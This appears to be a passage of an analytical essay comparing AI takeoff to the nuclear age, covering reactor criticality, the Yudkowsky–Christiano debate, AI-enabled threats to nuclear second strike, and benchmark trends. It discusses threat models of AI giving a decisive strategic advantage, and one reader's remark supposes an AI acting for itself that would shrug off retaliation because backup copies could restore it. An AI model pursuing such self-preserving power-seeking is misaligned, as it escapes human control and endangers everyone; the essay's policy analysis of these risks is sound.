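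Even the Chicago reactor took off slowly. When Enrico Fermi's team first ran it in December 1942, its multiplication factor was only about 1.0006, meaning that each generation of neutrons was about 0.06% larger than the last. Because a small share of the neutrons in any reactor emerge seconds or minutes late, its power doubled only about every two minutes, which gave the team plenty of time to shut it down.

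Fermi also knew that the reactor was about to go critical. Below the threshold, each neutron that enters a reactor leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) neutrons before the chain dies out. That is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. As the team added layers of graphite and uranium, the neutron count climbed faster and faster, and Fermi used the measurements to predict which layer would make the reactor critical. An hour before it went critical, the reactor was still useless as a source of power. People with the right theory could nevertheless see clearly that it was close, but AI researchers have no equivalent theory.

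Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds the reactor a confusing model for AI because neutrons disappear, while an AI keeps the improvements it makes to itself. Any system that can keep improving itself is therefore "critical" in some sense, however slowly it does so. He thinks the important question is whether the next discovery becomes easier, because the AI is smarter, or harder, because it has already made the easy ones.

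His objection weakens the example but doesn't refute it. Suppose that improvements last, and that each one leads on average to either 0.999 or 1.001 more. After 10,000 rounds, one initial improvement would have led to a total of about 1,000 improvements in the first case and 22 million in the second. After 1,000 rounds, the totals would be only about 630 and 1,700. A threshold still exists, but the two systems would look much alike for a long time. These averages would also change, for the reasons Alexander gives, so a system could cross the threshold and later fall back below it.

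Alexander suggests that people and AI systems will share the work of AI research, with the human share gradually shrinking. If so, AI that does two-thirds of the work would speed up research well before AI could do all of it. Yudkowsky has to assume a gap in which better AI barely helps, followed by a sudden leap, and Alexander sees no particular evidence for such a gap.

### Two kinds of nuclear suddenness

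Grace points out that the reactor and the bomb involve different kinds of abrupt change. Yudkowsky's comparison is about how one pile of uranium behaves as it passes a critical size, while the record of explosives is about how much stronger the best weapon became between 1940 and 1945.

| | A reactor going critical | The arrival of the atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What changed suddenly | The number of neutrons in one device | The strength of the best explosive anyone could make |
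| Why | Feedback passed a threshold | A new energy source, with nothing between it and chemical energy |
| How long it took | Minutes | Less than seven years from the discovery of fission to the first test |
| Proposed counterpart in AI | A system that improves itself | A method far more powerful than anything before it |

A reactor would pass through the same threshold even if nuclear bombs were no stronger than TNT, so the bombs' explosive power is no evidence that self-improving AI would take off quickly. Grace worries that people half-remember that AI is supposed to be like nuclear weapons and that nuclear weapons were a staggering leap, and conclude that AI will probably be one too.

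She sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the move from chemical to nuclear energy. Yudkowsky might say that general intelligence is one. He thinks today's systems mostly learn shallow patterns, and that a deeper ability to handle unfamiliar problems remains to be found. He may be right, but we would need evidence about how AI systems learn, which the strength of uranium doesn't provide.

### Choosing the comparison

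Alexander objects more broadly that people can find an analogy for any conclusion they like, a habit he calls "reference class tennis". One player says that AI will be slow because it is an economic transformation, like the Industrial Revolution. The other says it will be fast because it is an invention, like the nuclear bomb. The first replies that the computer was also an invention and took decades to become useful. Alexander extends the exchange to absurd comparisons, in which AI is slow like a turtle because it has a hard case and fast like a tiger because it is dangerous.

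As examples, Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and two systems from the AI company DeepMind, for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano prefers ships, computers, chess programs and world output. Counting examples will not settle the matter, because the count depends on which ones someone chose to list.

It is more useful to ask why a technology arrived suddenly and whether the same causes apply to AI. The bomb was sudden mainly because there was no energy source intermediate between chemical explosives and fission. A bomb that almost worked had no commercial value, so private companies had no reason to build one earlier. A government at war paid to try several methods at once and kept the work secret, so most people saw no progress until the bomb was used. Only some of these conditions apply to AI.

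### Copies, customers and visible progress

A country that had built one atomic bomb still had to produce more uranium or plutonium for the next one. This is largely why the American monopoly gave so little power at first. Software is much easier to copy. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, use that description to imagine a state with tens of millions of Oppenheimers at work on weapons, and tens of millions more for every new data centre. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most valuable work better than people.)

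AI could be more decisive than the bomb because its owner could copy it rather than wait years to build a stockpile. But easy copying also makes a lead harder to keep. After spies stole the design of Fat Man, Stalin still had to build reactors, while a thief who stole a trained AI system would need only enough computers to run it. Rivals can also train their own systems on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation.

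Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945–49, though he admits the comparison is imperfect. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic estimated that open models and foreign competitors would match it within 6 to 18 months, whereas the atomic monopoly lasted 49 months. A shorter lead could still matter if AI improves much faster than bombs did, but an estimate from the leading company is not strong evidence of how long the lead will last.

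Computer chips resemble fissile material more than software does. General Groves tried and failed to corner the supply of uranium, and the United States now restricts China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic claims that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Groves's failure is a reason not to rely on such figures.

AI also earns money long before it could be decisive. Chatbots have millions of customers even though they make mistakes, whereas an atomic bomb with only 90 per cent of the necessary plutonium would have had none. This supports Christiano's view that investors will fund the intermediate steps. They are also spending so much that they need a return along the way. Ferguson cites forecasts of up to $9 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which would require about $2.7 trillion a year in revenue to earn a 10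 per cent return after costs.

Yudkowsky allows that earlier systems may make money, but he doubts that they would transform the economy, because regulations and institutions slow the use of new technology. An AI could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design time is no longer the main delay in vaccinating people. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore the rules. On this view, companies could sell AI for years before a fast takeoff without those sales giving much warning of it.

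Advanced AI may also arrive far less visibly than the bomb did. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. No filter will detect the first superintelligent AI, meaning one that surpasses people in every intellectual task, so governments might argue for a long time about whether it existed. The article adds that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, so even a powerful AI might not change the world overnight.

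### Whether AI could defeat a second strike

Today several countries could use nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack, so an AI company or government trying to dominate the world would face a danger that Truman did not. AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense only if it removed or avoided that danger.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about this question in *Foreign Affairs* and then discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. They describe three ways to stop a rival from retaliating:

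| Method | How AI might help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Find and destroy every weapon | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to track submarines; search images for mobile launchers | Noisy oceans, decoys and camouflage; a single missed submarine may carry 200 warheads |
| Cut off commanders from their forces | Find weaknesses in warning and communication networks | Backup networks, bunkers 700 metres deep, and sealed orders aboard British submarines |
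| Shoot down the retaliating missiles | Tell real warheads from decoys; design cheaper interceptors | Cheap decoys, large salvos, nuclear torpedoes and smuggled bombs |

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. An attacker has to find submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, and can't rehearse the attack. The defender needs only to create doubt, often with simple measures such as covering roads with netting or playing recorded submarine sounds underwater. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located every Chinese weapon would believe it and risk the country by acting on it.

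They are less confident about a fast takeoff. A country whose AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt might briefly have a chance to strike. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became unexpectedly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to be sure of destroying them all. A network of sensors or interceptors takes years to build, and everyone can see it. But a country could secretly get better at analyzing data it already collects, so a rival might not know it needed to respond.

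Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried about falling military costs. Missile defence has failed partly because an interceptor costs more than the missile it has to stop ($10 million against $1 million in his example). He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading country's military costs by a factor of ten by doing most of the work of engineers and administrators. That country could then afford constellations of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

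Pimpale's figures do not quite support his argument. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but in his example of defence winning it costs $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to make components and manufacturing much cheaper. Pimpale expects it to, because the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing, but this is the least certain part of his forecast.

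*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also gives reasons to doubt the interceptors, estimating that more than 1,600 would be needed in orbit to destroy one North Korean missile reliably, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. At that rate, 40,000 interceptors could stop about 25 such missiles launched together from the same area. They might catch the few missiles that survived a first strike, but they could not stop a large salvo.

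The same essay nevertheless concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give their owners time. A country with its own strong AI industry, such as China, could use that time to make its forces harder to destroy. Russia, which lacks one, might keep its missiles but still lose its influence as its economy and conventional forces became obsolete. The essay argues that if the United States had suddenly had modern missiles in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had nuclear submarines, it would have been tempted to strike first. Deterrence survived new weapons because they came slowly enough for the other side to respond. The effect of AI on deterrence may therefore depend on the speed of takeoff, which is what people hope to learn from the nuclear comparison.

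A reader of the essay adds that an AI acting for itself might not fear retaliation the way a government does. Backup copies could restore it after a war, so it might accept damage that no country would.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would act before anyone gained such an advantage. A state that saw a rival close to dominating the world with AI would sabotage the rival's project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would then discourage every state from trying, an arrangement the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This works only if governments can tell how close a rival is, and the Modern War Institute article argues this is doubtful. Pimpale thinks that sabotage would have to come before the leader had trained very capable systems, and that direct attacks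 on data centres would probably start a war.

Ferguson fears that China might act early in a different way, by taking control of the seas around Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Stalin had no comparable way to halt American bomb production in 1946.

Defenders may also protect themselves in ways that make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments afraid of AI could give more officers the authority to launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless somebody regularly tells them not to. A weaker state could even threaten to ruin the world's climate by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which missile defence could not prevent.

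They also point out that deterrence protects only a country's most important interests. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk its own cities to defend it. A country with far better AI could win such wars against a rival's friends without attacking the rival's own territory. It would be more powerful than any state today but still unable to dictate to everyone.

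Winter-Levy makes a similar point about the limits of technological superiority. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they can't make it give up what it values most. He also notes that the United States did not use its early atomic lead against the Soviet Union, which he attributes mainly to moral and political restraint. But he leaves out the shortage of bombs, so the episode is weaker evidence than he suggests that a government with a truly overwhelming advantage would hold back.

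### Steady scores and sudden effects

AI's average performance has so far improved without a jump like that of 1945. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index, and the best score rose steadily up to September 2026. Progress in particular skills has been less even. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced systems, found that their results on cyberattack tasks were above the trend it had measured earlier.

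The index's steady rise counts against the idea that AI has already made a jump comparable to the atomic bomb, but it is much weaker evidence about the future. An average hides jumps in single skills, and a smooth rise in skill can have sudden consequences. Plutonium accumulated gradually at the Hanford reactors, and a chart of its production would have shown no jump in July 1945, when the first plutonium bomb was tested. Yet Fat Man needed about six kilograms of plutonium, and half that amount would not have made a bomb of that design.

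Something like this has already happened with language models. One traditional test measures how well a model predicts the next word in a set of newspaper articles. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on this test. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that no one could have told from the scores at which point a model would stop being a toy and become useful. People can match each new ability to a point on the curve only in hindsight.

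Christiano reasonably replies that critics who think test scores are the wrong measure should name a better one, such as the number of jobs AI does or the amount people pay for it, and he will predict gradual change in that too. Without such a measure, the claim that smooth trends hide a coming jump is hard to test, because no amount of steady progress would count against it. Alexander compares the situation to crossing a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. There may be a cliff just out of sight, but predicting one requires more evidence than expecting the slope to continue.

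Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one test, which was whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by about 2025. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores at gold-medal level. Alexander had said that such a result should move people slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. The shift should be small because early success in one contest can come from a trend that is steep but smooth.

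Some effects have thresholds because of how the world works, whatever happens inside the AI. Cyberattack is one. Ferguson cites the argument that an attacker needs to find a single weakness, while a defender has to find and repair them all. For a disarming nuclear strike the position is reversed, because the attacker has to find everything. Suppose a country has twelve missile submarines at sea, and a rival's chance of tracking each one does not depend on the others:

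| Chance of tracking each submarine | Chance of tracking all twelve |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent |

An improvement in sensor performance from 90 to 99 per cent would look routine on a chart, but it would raise the chance of finding the whole fleet from about one in four to nearly nine in ten. Even then, the attacker would face about one chance in nine that at least one submarine survived to retaliate, and a doubt of that kind was enough to restrain Kennedy in 1962.
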